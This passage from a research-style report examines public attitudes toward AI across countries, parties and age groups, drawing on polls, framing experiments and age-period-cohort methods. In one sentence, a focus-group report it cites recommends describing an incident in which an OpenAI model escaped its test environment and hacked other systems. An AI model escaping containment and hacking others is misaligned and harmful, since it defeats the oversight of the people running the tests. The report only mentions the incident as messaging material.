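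The experiments support only the narrow claim that Japanese and Chinese people are less bothered than Americans when a machine seems human or emotional. None of them included South Koreans. Animism is at best a partial reason why so few South Koreans were mainly concerned about AI in daily life, since that question is at least as much about jobs and phones as about androids.

### Warnings, frames and messengers

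The gaps between countries would matter less if a few news stories could remove them. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest test of warnings about human extinction, with 10,800 participants in three online experiments between February and June 2024. All three recruited Americans, and the second also recruited 1,500 people in Britain. A control group read no headlines. Each of the other groups read five headlines with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits.

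Headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which ratings rose by 0.31, but this increase was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. People in every group still considered present harms more likely than catastrophe.

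Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence that extinction warnings distract the public from harms that are already happening, as critics often say they do. In their first experiment, the warnings raised the rating of AI's capacity for present harm by 0.18 on the five-point scale. In the second, they lowered the expected impact of present harms by 0.42 on a ten-point scale, but this result was just short of significance after correction, and the third experiment did not replicate it.

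Longer texts change opinion more than short ones. In a May 2024 experiment with about 3,000 Americans, some read a mock news article of roughly 400 words on AI's risks, others read one on its benefits, and the rest read only a definition. The negative article lowered support for developing AI by 0.67 on a seven-point scale, and the positive one raised it by 0.24. The negative article also raised the importance people gave to federal regulation by 0.21, while the positive one had no effect on it. An earlier American experiment used a single sentence. Support for AI development was 58% without a sentence, 59% after a positive one and 55% after a negative one.

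Each mock article covered jobs, health care, public safety and education together, so the experiment cannot show which argument caused the effect. Participants also read only one side, whereas outside an experiment someone who reads an alarming article may well see an enthusiastic advertisement the next day.

Campaigners disagree about which risks to emphasise. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting mobilisation and that concern rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. The lead author works for the Seismic Foundation, which has an interest in finding effective messages. The consultancy Engagious ran focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women registered their reactions as they listened. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends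 beginning with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, then describing an incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked others, and ending with future catastrophe. It describes this sequence as persuasive across both sexes and ideologies.

The two recommendations partly agree, since both begin with harms that people can recognise in their own lives. But focus groups have no control group, and a message that people like at first may not change what they think a day later. The results also provide little evidence about party cues. Liberals and conservatives may both welcome a warning from a neutral source, then divide over it once party leaders take sides.

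In one experiment, positive claims about AI's environmental effects reduced support for regulation and negative claims raised it, and it made little difference whether the claims were attributed to a scientist or a journalist. People may react more strongly when they suspect a political motive. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, a strong warning that a chatbot was politically biased made it less persuasive, but lowered general trust in AI chatbots by only 0.10 standard deviations. Calling one chatbot biased seems to leave most of people's wider trust intact, at least after a single warning.

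### How long a message lasts

Researchers measured the effects of the extinction headlines and mock articles within the same survey, when the text was fresh in participants' minds and they could probably guess its purpose. They did not test participants again weeks later.

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, reported a much bigger shift, but they too surveyed people only before and after the event. It was a talk and debate at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote. Afterwards, the 89 people who answered both surveys gave a median estimate of 70% for the chance of an AI catastrophe. Among those who had known little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Among self-described experts, 20% lowered theirs and nobody raised it.

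People who attend an evening on human extinction are more interested in the subject than the average voter, and some may have answered the second survey to please the speakers. The contrast between newcomers and experts is more useful than the median. It suggests that people's opinions about AI catastrophe change easily while they know little about it and become fixed as they learn more. Alternatively, the experts may have already heard these arguments and taken them into account.

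Research on political persuasion gives a rough idea of how fast such effects fade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed a political issue with an AI that tried to change their minds. Between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained after a month. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) followed 2,782 people for 5 to 10 months. By then, 14% of the AI's effect remained, and the effect of human persuaders was too small to detect.

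If the effect of the extinction headlines faded at those rates, it would fall from 0.28 points to about 0.11 after a month and 0.04 after most of a year. The effect of headlines could fade faster than that of a conversation, since reading takes less effort than arguing. But people who follow the news see similar warnings repeatedly, which counteracts the fading. Experiments that expose people to a message once measure short-term changes in opinion. National attitudes that have lasted for years must come from an influence that keeps recurring or an early one with lasting effects.

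### What using AI changes

Prediction 1 was that familiarity calms people, and American adults who use generative AI are indeed more positive about its effects. In *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport* (2026), which analyses a survey from August 2024, users' odds of giving a more favourable answer were about 1.7 times those of non-users, after adjusting for age, education, income, ideology and other traits. As with the country averages, though, this may be because optimists are more likely to try the technology.

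Giving people AI to use has had narrower effects in experiments. In one, trying a chatbot reduced fear of AI in familiar, concrete areas such as medicine, but it did not reduce fear of more abstract or speculative uses or change hopes for what AI could do for society. This fits Slovic's two dimensions, since contact makes a technology less strange but not necessarily less dreaded.

Longer contact changes how people see the chatbot more than how far they trust it. *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes* compared five days of friendly conversation with an AI to a period of keeping a journal, in 52 people who did both. Their trust in AI chatbots was almost the same after the conversations (3.30) as after the journal (3.25), but they thought the technology was much more empathetic after the conversations, by 0.74 standard deviations. *Attitudes towards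 AI counseling* found that chatting with an AI counsellor did not change people's general attitudes to AI, either among 55 who knew it was an AI or among another 55 who believed it was human.

These samples are too small to rule out modest changes. With about 55 people answering twice, an experiment can reliably detect only a shift of roughly 0.4 standard deviations or more, so using AI could have moved attitudes as much as a typical news headline does without either experiment detecting it. The trials were also short, and using a friendly chatbot for a week is unlike working for a year in an office where a chatbot is replacing colleagues.

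Danish researchers followed people for longer, without assigning anyone to use AI. They asked the same 5,899 people about AI in healthcare in 2022, before ChatGPT, and again in 2024. At first, more than a third were unsure about its benefits and risks. *ChatGPT Use Reduces Uncertainty on Healthcare AI*, a trade report on the results, describes less uncertainty among people who had used ChatGPT, while general scepticism grew over the same period. ChatGPT may not explain the difference, because people who chose to use it may have been about to form an opinion anyway.

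The Danish result could explain why worry persists as use grows. Using AI gives undecided people an opinion, perhaps a more favourable one than they would otherwise have formed, but events and news can make the whole public more sceptical at the same time. None of these studies found that using AI made people more afraid. They give more support to the idea that it reduces fear of everyday uses and leaves fear of remote ones unchanged.

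### The same message in different countries

Only one of the experiments with messages about AI risk, Hoes and Gilardi's second, covered two countries. These were Britain and the United States, whose publics are both among the more worried about AI. We don't know how the same headlines would affect Koreans, Indians or Nigerians. Their views might change more, as the Harvard newcomers' did, because fewer of them have heard a lot about AI. Their views might also revert sooner, if opinions that form quickly are easier to change.

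Castelo and Sarvary's third experiment comes closest to testing one message in two cultures. A line about the robot Pepper's emotions made Americans less comfortable and Japanese participants, if anything, more comfortable. Similarly, the label "chatbot" made Americans approve much less of a friendly conversation but had little effect on approval among Chinese participants. Both messages were about machines that seem human, so they do not show that a warning about job losses or cyberattacks would work differently in each country. Warnings that depend on a machine having a will of its own are more likely to work differently. Three quarters of Ge and colleagues' Chinese respondents wanted their ideal AI to have autonomy, so a campaign that only tells people AI is becoming autonomous could alarm Americans but appeal to Chinese audiences.

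## How opinion has moved since ChatGPT

Worry about AI rose sharply around the time ChatGPT came out in November 2022. In some American polls it eased a little up to 2025 and then rose again. An experiment can measure how one article or one week with a chatbot changes people's views, but pollsters can measure the combined effect of the articles, products and warnings since ChatGPT's release only by repeating the same question.

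### The rise of 2023

Americans leaned mildly in favour of AI before ChatGPT, according to two surveys described in *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2026). In 2018, Zhang and Dafoe found that 41% of American adults supported developing AI and 22% opposed it, with most of the others taking neither side. From 2020 to April 2022, Jones ran a weekly survey that asked Americans to rate their view from 1 (strong opposition) to 7 (strong support). The average never fell below the midpoint of 4 in 82 weeks, and in April 2022 it was 4.48.

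Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) reports the full American series for the question about concern and excitement, which began in November 2021, in percentages of adults.

| Survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 |
| December 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 |
| July–August 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 |
| August 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 |
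| June 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 |
| June 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 |

The 2021 survey described AI as computer programs that do things like recognise speech or pictures, so its figures are only roughly comparable with the rest. The wording is the same from the December 2022 survey onward. Concern was still at 38% in that survey, about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, and rose to 52% less than eight months later.

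Other countries moved in the same direction. Ipsos has run its AI Monitor five times since 2022, and nervousness is now higher in every country than it was in 2022. Almost all of the rise came between the 2022 and 2023 waves, before and after ChatGPT's release. Gillespie and colleagues compared 17 countries in 2022, before ChatGPT, with the same countries in 2024. They found that people trusted AI less and worried about it more, although more of them were using it.

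A rise this fast has to be a period effect. Deaths and eighteenth birthdays replace only one or two in every hundred American adults each year, so generational replacement could have moved the American figure by only about a point in eight months, and it rose by 14. Greater awareness explains only part of the rise. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), the share of Americans who had heard a lot about AI grew from 26% in 2022 to 33% in 2023. Even if everyone in that seven-point increase also became concerned, they would account for only half of the rise.

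It is harder to say which events were responsible. In the same months, OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model, and hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a public statement about the risk of human extinction from AI. Annual surveys cannot separate the effect of using a chatbot from the effect of reading that its makers feared it.

### Three years without much change

American concern about AI has stayed between 50% and 52% in all four of Pew's surveys since the summer of 2023. The 2026 survey has a margin of error of 1.8 points, so chance alone could explain any of the changes between surveys.

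Prediction 1 was that worry should fall as people get used to AI, unless something makes AI seem more dangerous. The share of Americans who had heard a lot about AI grew from 33% in 2023 to 48% in 2026, but worry did not fall. Worry may have stayed flat because hearing about AI does not calm people, or because it does calm them but advances in the technology alarmed them about as much. The systems Americans were judging in 2026 were far more capable than the chatbots of 2023.

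Gallup's figures changed more than Pew's. The share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Comparing only 2023 and 2026 would miss this dip. Pew's figures of 52%, 51%, 50% and 52% also dip, but by too little to distinguish from chance.

One reason for the difference may be that Pew's question doesn't capture changes among people who are already concerned. In 2026, 52% of Americans were mainly concerned about AI but only 39% thought it did more harm than good, so at least 13% were concerned but did not think AI was harmful on balance. They can become much more negative and still give Pew the same answer.

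Answers to questions about particular harms also shifted, while answers to the general question held steady. The share of Americans expecting AI to lead to fewer jobs rose by seven points between 2024 and 2026, and the share expecting it to make little difference to jobs fell from 14% to 10%. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in education rose from 54% in April 2025 to 64% in March 2026, while the share with no opinion fell from 15% to 9%. Over the same period, the share who thought businesses were not open enough about their use of AI rose from 73% to 76%, an increase small enough to be chance.

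### A daily survey of support

Annual polls cannot show when opinion turned. Jones's newer survey can come closer, because it has run every day since 18 April 2024. Each day software picks 11 new people at random from about 90,000 American users of Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They earn 30 cents for a survey that takes about two minutes. For the main item, they rate how far they agree with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence" on a seven-point scale, which Jones scores from -3 to +3.

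By 31 May 2026, 8,551 people had answered. Average support fell from 0.99 over the first 30 days, about "somewhat agree", to 0.46 over the last 30. Jones gives a margin of about 0.05 either way for both averages, which looks too small because only about 330 people answered in each period. Judging by how widely answers varied in the comparison of men and women, the margin should be closer to 0.18. Even so, the fall of 0.53 is about twice what chance could easily produce.

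Support rose before it fell. Jones fitted two straight lines to the daily averages and found that the best fit had them meeting on 18 April 2025. The standard error was 19 days, so the turn probably came between mid-March and late May. Support rose by about 0.41 points a year before the turn and fell by about 0.98 points a year after it. Those slopes put the peak at roughly 1.4, which means support fell by about one point in 13 months.

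Jones rightly calls this analysis speculative. The method always gives a turning date, even when opinion turns gradually over half a year. The two lines also explain only about a quarter of the variation in the daily averages, mostly because each average comes from 11 people. But the timing fits Gallup's results, in which the figure for harm was lower in 2025 than in 2023 and then rose, even though the two organisations recruit people in quite different ways.

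The respondents were volunteers, which limits how well they represent the public, and only about 5% were 65 or over. Because they earn money from small online tasks, they may also notice sooner than others when AI replaces writers and illustrators, and a few said they had lost work to it. A constant bias would distort the level of support but not the direction of the trend, whereas a changing bias, for example from a shift in Prolific's membership, could produce a trend by itself.

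The level of support is also hard to compare with earlier years. The 2022 average of 4.48 on the old scale corresponds to 0.48 on the new one, almost exactly the figure for May 2026. The apparent doubling of support between 2022 and 2024, while concern rose by 14 points, is more likely due to the change of wording than to a real shift, because people who agree with statements out of habit raise the score on the new question but did not on the old one. Actual support in May 2026 may therefore have been below its 2022 level.

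Respondents could explain their answers, and 5,965 did. The odds that an explanation mentioned water or electricity multiplied by about 6.5 each year. Data centres use a lot of both, so some of the decline may come from local complaints about them that had little to do with AI itself when the survey began.

A loss of trust in other people can explain very little of the drop in support. Respondents who thought most people can be trusted had an average support of 1.11, and those who thought you can't be too careful averaged 0.89. Even if every trusting American had become wary and their support had fallen to match, average support would have dropped by at most 0.22, less than a quarter of the drop since the peak. Jones did not ask about trust in companies or the government, which matters more for Prediction 3.

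Jones predicted that average support would be 0.01 in December 2026 and negative in 2027. The forecast depends heavily on which trend is extended. Continuing the decline since April 2025 gives about -0.11 by mid-December, while continuing the average slope over the whole survey gives about 0.27. Jones grants that extrapolation is "perhaps ill-advised". An earlier paper using the same survey, *Americans' Support for AI Development*, reported that support was growing, based on 4,067 respondents. At 11 respondents a day, that is about a year of data, ending within days of when support began to fall. Extending that year's rise would have given a forecast of about 1.8 for May 2026, four times the actual figure.

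### Republicans and Democrats

Until late 2024, American Republicans and Democrats differed little on this question. Since December 2024, the month after Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress, Republicans in Jones's survey have supported AI development more than Democrats have. Jones suggests that people may welcome a powerful technology more when their own party controls the government. Jones also mentions Elon Musk's growing association with AI, which may have put Democrats off, and the industry's commercial growth, which may have appealed to Republicans.

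If the gap depends on which party holds power, it should shrink or reverse when Democrats next win the presidency. If it comes from the particular people associated with AI, such as Musk, it could last as long as they stay prominent. Neither explanation accounts well for the general decline, because the gap opened about four months before support began to fall.

Pew also found slightly more concern among Democrats than Republicans. As Roser notes, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were mainly concerned about AI in June 2026, and only about one in ten in either party were mainly excited. The seven-point gap in concern is small compared with the party gaps on abortion or guns. A University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) survey of 2,519 American adults in October 2025 also found that AI was not a polarised issue, much as in 2022. In total, 48.6% thought AI was very or extremely risky for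 society. The partisan difference the survey found was in how far people trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind.

The direction of the party gap fits Prediction 2, since Democrats tend to be more egalitarian than Republicans, but the speed at which it opened does not. Worldviews take years to form, so they should have divided the parties well before 2024. A gap that opens within weeks of an election is more likely to come from people following their party. Views formed this way can become fixed, as Americans' views of climate change did, or reverse when the party changes its position.

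### Whether countries are becoming more alike

Nervousness about AI rose in every country Ipsos surveyed between 2022 and 2023. An equal rise everywhere would leave the differences between countries unchanged, so ChatGPT's release need not have made national opinions more or less alike. The important question is whether opinion has since moved more in some countries than in others.

Opinion shifted in some countries in 2025 and 2026. According to Ipsos, excitement about AI fell by 8 points in both Britain and Germany and rose by 7 points in South Africa. Ipsos surveyed about 735 people per country on average in 2026. With random samples of that size, a change of up to five points between two waves could easily be chance, so these three changes are probably real. But they are among the largest across 32 countries and two questions. About three changes in a set that size would exceed five points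 by chance alone, and the largest measured changes tend to overstate the real ones.

Nervousness rose earlier in India. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026) reports that it increased by 14 points there between 2024 and 2025, more than in any other country in the Ipsos survey, while excitement rose by only 2 points. By 2026 Indians were about as nervous as Britons but still far more excited. If these changes hold up, countries are becoming more alike in their nervousness about AI but less alike in their excitement.

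Under Prediction 4, differences between countries should change only as younger generations replace older ones. India's 14-point rise in a year is much too fast for that, but the data come from an online panel of fairly affluent people, and a change in who joined could account for some of the rise.

Pew's surveys give a less clear picture. Lippert reports that awareness of AI grew between 2025 and 2026, but that concern grew only in some places. The rise in American concern was small enough to be chance, and South Koreans no longer leaned towards excitement. Two surveys a year apart, with different lists of countries, can't establish a trend. But if concern is rising in rich countries that used to be calm and staying level in the United States, rich publics are becoming more alike, and the American public looks more like an early case than an exception.

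The same problem affects any global average. If an average of 50% of people are nervous across 28 countries, and the pollster adds four countries where 65% are, the average rises to almost 52% although nobody has changed their mind. Ipsos has changed its list several times, so the trend is only reliable when it compares the same countries in both years.

The ranking of the most and least favourable countries has changed less than the gaps between them. South Koreans were more favourable to AI than Americans in 2020 and less concerned in 2025. Indians were among the publics most favourable to AI in 2020 and among the most excited in 2026. Japan was near the top in 2020, but Stanford HAI notes that in 2025 it had some of the lowest rates of agreement in the Ipsos survey. Ipsos asks people whether they agree with hopeful and anxious statements about AI, and low agreement with both may reflect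 how people answer surveys more than a change in opinion. Pew's 2020 survey instead asked Japanese people to choose between good and bad.

### What a steady average can hide

All of these figures come from repeated cross-sections, which show only the minimum number of people who changed their minds. The share of Americans who were concerned rose from 50% to 52% between 2025 and 2026, but anywhere from 2 to 98 people in every hundred could have moved into or out of the concerned group.

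A flat average can also hide groups moving in opposite directions. Park (2026) reports in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* that concern rose among young adults while the national figure stayed at about half.

Changes in poll totals don't show how individuals changed their minds. In Quinnipiac's polling on AI and education, the undecided share fell by six points and the share expecting harm rose by ten. This could mean that undecided people came to expect harm, but it could also mean that some of them came to expect good while people who had expected good came to expect harm.

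Interviewing the same people again would settle this, though two interviews are not enough. Someone who feels torn about AI may say "equally concerned and excited" one June and "more concerned" the next without having changed their mind at all. With three interviews, researchers can separate careless answering from real change, provided that people answer equally carelessly each time and that their later changes of mind don't depend on earlier ones. They need the correlations between the first and second answers (*r*₁₂), the second and third (*r*₂₃), and the first and third (*r*₁₃):

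reliability of the answers = *r*₁₂ × *r*₂₃ / *r*₁₃

stability of the attitude from first to second interview = *r*₁₃ / *r*₂₃

If people answer a year apart and *r*₁₂ and *r*₂₃ are both 0.5, many of them seem to have changed their minds. But if *r*₁₃ is 0.45, the reliability is 0.56 and the stability is 0.9, so people's answers are noisy but their views hardly change. If *r*₁₃ is 0.25, the reliability is 1 and the stability is 0.5, so the answers reflect what people thought each time, and they really did change their minds. With a yearly stability of 0.9, people's attitudes after five years would still correlate at 0.59 with their attitudes now. With a stability of 0.5, the correlation would be 0.03, and a politician who knew who worries about AI today could predict almost nothing about who will worry then.

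The Danish study of AI in healthcare surveyed the same people only twice, so the researchers could not tell how much of the change in opinion was noise. Views of AI in hospitals may also be more or less stable than views of AI in general. Pew and Gallup both draw their American samples from standing panels whose members answer many surveys, so either could estimate that noise using any members who have answered its AI question three times.

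## Whether generations differ

In 2024, Americans under 30 worried less about AI than any other age group. By 2026, more than half of them were mainly concerned, and they were nearly as worried as people over 65. How long this lasts depends on what caused it. If young people worry because they are looking for their first proper job, most of them will stop once they have careers, and the next group of 20-year-olds will worry instead. If recent news alarmed them, they may calm down when the news changes. But if they have formed a lasting view of AI at an impressionable age, they will still hold it at 70.

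Even an excellent survey repeated for decades cannot separate age, period and cohort effects without assumptions or evidence from outside the data.

### One set of figures, several histories

A person's age is the year of the survey minus the year of their birth. Suppose that concern about AI follows straight lines:

concern = *m* + *a* × age + *p* × survey year + *c* × birth year

Here *m* is a constant, *a* is how many points concern rises with each year of age, *p* with each calendar year, and *c* with each later year of birth. Adding any number *k* to *a* and *c* and subtracting it from *p* changes everybody's predicted concern by *k* × (age + birth year − survey year), which is zero because age plus birth year equals the survey year. Infinitely many sets of slopes therefore fit the data equally well, and a larger sample doesn't narrow them down.

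Four invented figures show the difficulty.

| Share concerned | Age 25 | Age 35 |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 30% | 35% |
| 2026 | 40% | 45% |

An ageing explanation and a generational explanation both fit all four figures exactly. In the ageing explanation, concern rises by 0.5 points with each year of age and by 1 point with each calendar year, and birth year makes no difference. In the generational explanation, concern rises by 1.5 points with each calendar year and is 0.5 points lower for each later year of birth, and age makes no difference.

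The ageing and generational readings lead to different predictions if events stop pushing concern up after 2026. On the ageing reading, concern stays level, because each new group of 25-year-olds resembles the last. On the generational reading, the 25-year-olds of 2026 stay at 40% as they get older, so concern among 35-year-olds drops from 45% to 40% by 2036, and the public as a whole slowly becomes less worried.

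A panel, which surveys the same people repeatedly, does not separate the effect of ageing from the effect of events, because every member gets a year older each year. The people who were 25 in 2016 went from 30% to 45% by the time they were 35. A panel would measure that rise precisely, but the rise could come from ageing, from events or from any mixture of the two.

The ambiguity affects only steady trends. If concern jumps in a single year at every age, neither gradual ageing nor the gradual turnover of generations can explain it. The effect of a sudden event, such as the release of ChatGPT, is therefore easier to identify than a slow drift. If people born around 2000 differ from those born ten years earlier and those born ten years later, and the difference lasts, their birth cohort is distinct whatever the steady trends are.

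### Ways round the problem, and a quarrel about them

The most cautious approach is to estimate a range. Fosse and Winship (2019), in *Bounding Analyses of Age-Period-Cohort Effects*, start with what the data determine and add assumptions only about the direction of effects. In the example, a researcher might assume that people do not become less worried as they age, and that later generations are not more worried than earlier ones. The age slope must then be between 0 and 0.5, the period slope between 1 and 1.5, and the cohort slope between −0.5 and 0. If events stopped affecting concern, it would hold steady or fall by up to half a point a year. Dropping either assumption makes the range much wider.

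Researchers who want a single answer need a stronger assumption. They can assume that one effect is zero, for instance that growing older does not in itself change anyone's view of AI. In the example, this leads directly to the generational reading, so the conclusion comes from the assumption rather than the data. A better approach replaces one of the three effects with a measured cause. A researcher could use the number of news stories about AI instead of the survey year, since news coverage does not rise by the same amount every year. This works only if news coverage is the whole reason the year matters.

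The dispute is mostly about hierarchical models, which the sociologists Yang and Land proposed in 2006. Their model groups respondents by both survey year and birth cohort. It fits a curve for age and treats the effects of years and cohorts as random departures from an average of zero. This produces a single answer without obviously assuming that any one effect is absent.

Bell and Jones (2014), in *Another 'Futile Quest'?*, tested the model on simulated data whose true trends they knew. They found that it could attribute a trend to the wrong effect, partly because it keeps the estimated departures for years and cohorts small. Applied to the four figures above, this favours a third reading, with slopes of about 0.7 for age, 0.8 for period and 0.2 for cohort. That reading also fits exactly, and it implies a slow *rise* in concern once events stop mattering. Defenders of the model replied that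 the straight-line trends in Bell and Jones's simulations are unusual in real data. They may be right about subjects with half a century of surveys, but surveys about AI cover so few years that a curve is hard to distinguish from a straight line, so the method suits AI poorly.

### Young and old at a single moment

For years, studies usually found that younger people liked AI more. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen review the American research in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025). That research includes Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey, in which older people were less supportive of developing AI, and a 2024 poll in which younger people were more likely to trust it.

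Poushter and colleagues found that in most of the 25 countries Pew surveyed in 2025, adults aged 50 and over were more likely than those aged 18 to 34 to be mainly concerned about AI. In Greece, the figures were 59% and 18%. In many of these countries, older people were less likely to answer, so the gap among people with an opinion was even wider. The age gap was small in the United States.

Ipsos's 2026 survey of 32 countries seems to contradict this. Under-35s were the most nervous age group, though only slightly above the average for all ages (52% against 50%), and they were also the most excited, at 56%. The two surveys are compatible if young people feel more of both emotions, since people who are both nervous and excited would mostly answer "equally both" in Pew's survey. Much of the age gap in Pew's survey may therefore be a gap in excitement.

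Young people can be more worried than older people about AI's effect on work. According to The Next Web (2026), a European Commission survey of 18 member states in spring 2026 found that fear of losing jobs to AI was highest among younger, poorer and less educated people. Europe's young adults may well worry less than their parents about AI in daily life but more about its effect on their pay.

Prediction 4, that the young should worry more wherever prosperity is recent, does poorly here. Greece became much richer in the decades after the Second World War, so by Inglehart's reasoning older Greeks should accept AI more readily than younger ones, but the opposite is true. A defender could answer that Greeks now under 35 are the ones who remember scarcity, because they grew up during the debt crisis. That may be so, but if the theory can explain either result, it is not much use for forecasting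 which generation will worry more.

People born in the same years can also differ widely between countries. Trellis' *Global AI sentiment gap emerges between Gen Z in U.S. and China* reports that 40% of Americans in Generation Z (usually defined as people born between 1997 and 2012) called the dangers of AI "very serious", compared with about 13% in China. Some Chinese respondents may have been cautious about criticising a national priority, but the 27-point gap is more than twice the largest difference between any two American age groups in Pew's 2026 survey. This fits Mannheim's view that being born at the same time is not enough to make people a generation.

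Age may also affect whom people trust to regulate AI. In Pew's 2025 survey, a median of 27% of adults trusted China to do so and 60% did not, but The National (2025) notes that young adults gave China some of its highest ratings. If this pattern lasts, it could matter for international agreements on AI even where young and old are equally worried about the technology.

### How young Americans changed their minds

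Park reports the percentage of each American age group that was more concerned than excited about AI. The question's wording changed slightly after 2021.

| Survey | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

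Concern rose at every age between 2022 and 2023, as expected after an event that everyone heard about. Since then it has risen by 13 points among under-30s and fallen by 12 among people aged 50 to 64, reversing two thirds of that older group's increase between 2021 and 2023. The national figure was 52% in both 2023 and 2026 despite these opposite shifts.

In Pew's data, the gap between the oldest and youngest groups shrank from 20 points to 4 between 2024 and 2026. Straight-line effects of age, period and cohort cannot produce this change, whatever their slopes, because under the formula above the gap between two fixed ages stays the same from year to year. Whatever happened in those two years affected the young much more than the old.

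New 18-year-olds cannot account for the 16-point rise since 2024 either. Ten of the twelve birth years in the 18–29 group in 2024 were still in it in 2026. If those ten had stayed at 39% and every newcomer had been worried, the group would have reached only about 49%, not 55%. Many people already in their late teens and twenties must have changed their minds. The eight-point rise in the last year is only a little more than chance could produce in a group this size, but the 16-point rise over two years is far too big to be chance.

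Jones found the same pattern in support for developing AI, using the daily survey of paid volunteers. Support fell more slowly among older people, by 0.092 points a year less on the seven-point scale for every ten years of age. The average respondent was about 40, and support fell by about 0.33 points a year overall, so it fell by roughly 0.45 points a year for a 25-year-old and 0.1 for a 65-year-old. Age hardly mattered early in the survey, and older people became more supportive than younger people only later. The sample included just 412 people aged 65 or over, so the estimate for that group relies heavily on the trend among middle-aged people. Age and time together explained less than 2% of the differences between respondents. Even so, the direction was the same in a volunteer sample and a random one, so a quirk of either sample is unlikely to explain the result.

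Gallup's surveys of Generation Z, which include teenagers, also found that feelings about AI became more negative. The share who said AI made them feel excited fell from more than a third in 2025 to less than a quarter a year later, while the share who felt angry rose to about three in ten.

By early 2026, young Americans had become the age group most pessimistic about where AI is heading. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *How opinions and use of AI differ by age*, report that 48% of under-30s expected AI to be bad for society over the next 20 years, compared with 35% of people aged 65 and over. Part of this 13-point gap arises because older people were more often unsure. Among those who gave a definite view, the shares were about 52% and 44%. For AI's effect on respondents themselves, excluding the unsure cuts the gap between the youngest and oldest from nine points to about three.

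The age groups barely differed on one question, with 61% to 65% of each saying that AI was advancing too quickly. That question is more relevant to safety regulation than questions about excitement over AI products, so this evidence suggests that an American politician who wanted to slow AI down would not have to choose between young and old voters.

### Jobs, chatbots and party

Fear for jobs may explain the change among the young, who are trying to start careers. The share of under-30s expecting AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026, compared with a rise from 69% to 72% among people aged 50 to 64 and from 58% to 63% among those aged 65 and over. That only brought under-30s level with people aged 30 to 49, 74% of whom expected fewer jobs in 2026 but who were less likely than under-30s to think AI would be bad for society. Expecting fewer jobs may be worse for someone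 who does not have one yet. In that case the worry belongs to a stage of life and should ease as people find work, unless the jobs do disappear.

Use of AI does not explain the change well. Prediction 1 was that people who use AI a lot should worry less. The table compares Pew's figures for chatbot use with those for concern. Pew changed its question about use between the two years, so the increases in use are approximate.

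| Age | Use chatbots, 2024 | Use chatbots, 2026 | Change in concern, 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 55% | 66% | +16 |
| 30–49 | 41% | 61% | +4 |
| 50–64 | 25% | 42% | −9 |
| 65 and over | 12% | 23% | 0 |

Among people aged 50 to 64, use rose and concern fell, as predicted. Among under-30s, both rose. Under-30s were already the most familiar with chatbots, yet their concern rose the most, so unfamiliarity is unlikely to explain the rise. But these are group averages, and the young people who use chatbots most may still be the least concerned in their age group.

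Young people's experiences with chatbots may matter more than how often they use them. Under-30s are about evenly divided on whether chatbots help their creativity (25%) or hurt it (20%). Counting only people who use chatbots, about 30% of under-30s think their creativity has suffered, compared with about 9% of those aged 65 and over. A fifth of under-30s have also turned to a chatbot for emotional support or advice, compared with 2% of the oldest group. Some young Americans seem to have got used to chatbots and found things they dislike, whereas Slovic's idea of familiarity assumes that people get used to a hazard and find it harmless.

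Party politics is a weaker explanation for the rise in young people's concern. Young Americans lean towards the Democrats, and Democrats in Jones's survey have been less supportive of AI than Republicans since December 2024, about when young people's opinion began to turn. But the gap in concern between the parties was only seven points in 2026. Even if Democrats outnumbered Republicans among under-30s by 20 points more than among older people, this would account for less than one point of the 16-point rise.

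### Whether there is an AI generation yet

According to the formative-years theory, people's views of AI should form in their late teens and early twenties and change little after that. Some American figures count against this. In 2023, when worry rose fastest, it rose most among people over 50, whose views should have been the hardest to change. Worry among those aged 50 to 64 later fell by twelve points, which is also hard to reconcile with fixed opinions. If everyone had kept their 2023 view, the group's figure would have fallen by only about two points, as people in their late forties, who were less worried, moved into the group and people in their early sixties moved out.

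The theory's defenders can reasonably reply that people resist change only once they have an opinion, and few older people had one about chatbots in 2023. But by that reasoning, the theory does not yet show that young people have settled views either. The view of AI that young Americans held in 2021 did not last. Among those aged 18 to 29 that year, concern rose from 31% to roughly 53% by 2026, when they were 23 to 34.

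The change since 2024 looks more like the start of a cohort effect, which some sociologists define as an event that affects the young differently from everyone else. Pew's and Jones's figures both suggest this pattern, but nobody can know yet whether the difference will persist. People who were 18 to 25 when ChatGPT came out were born between about 1997 and 2004. At the end of 2026 they are 22 to 29, so all of them are still in the youngest group. Because the "AI generation" and "young adults" are for now almost the same people, no statistical method can separate the effect of generation from the effect of age.

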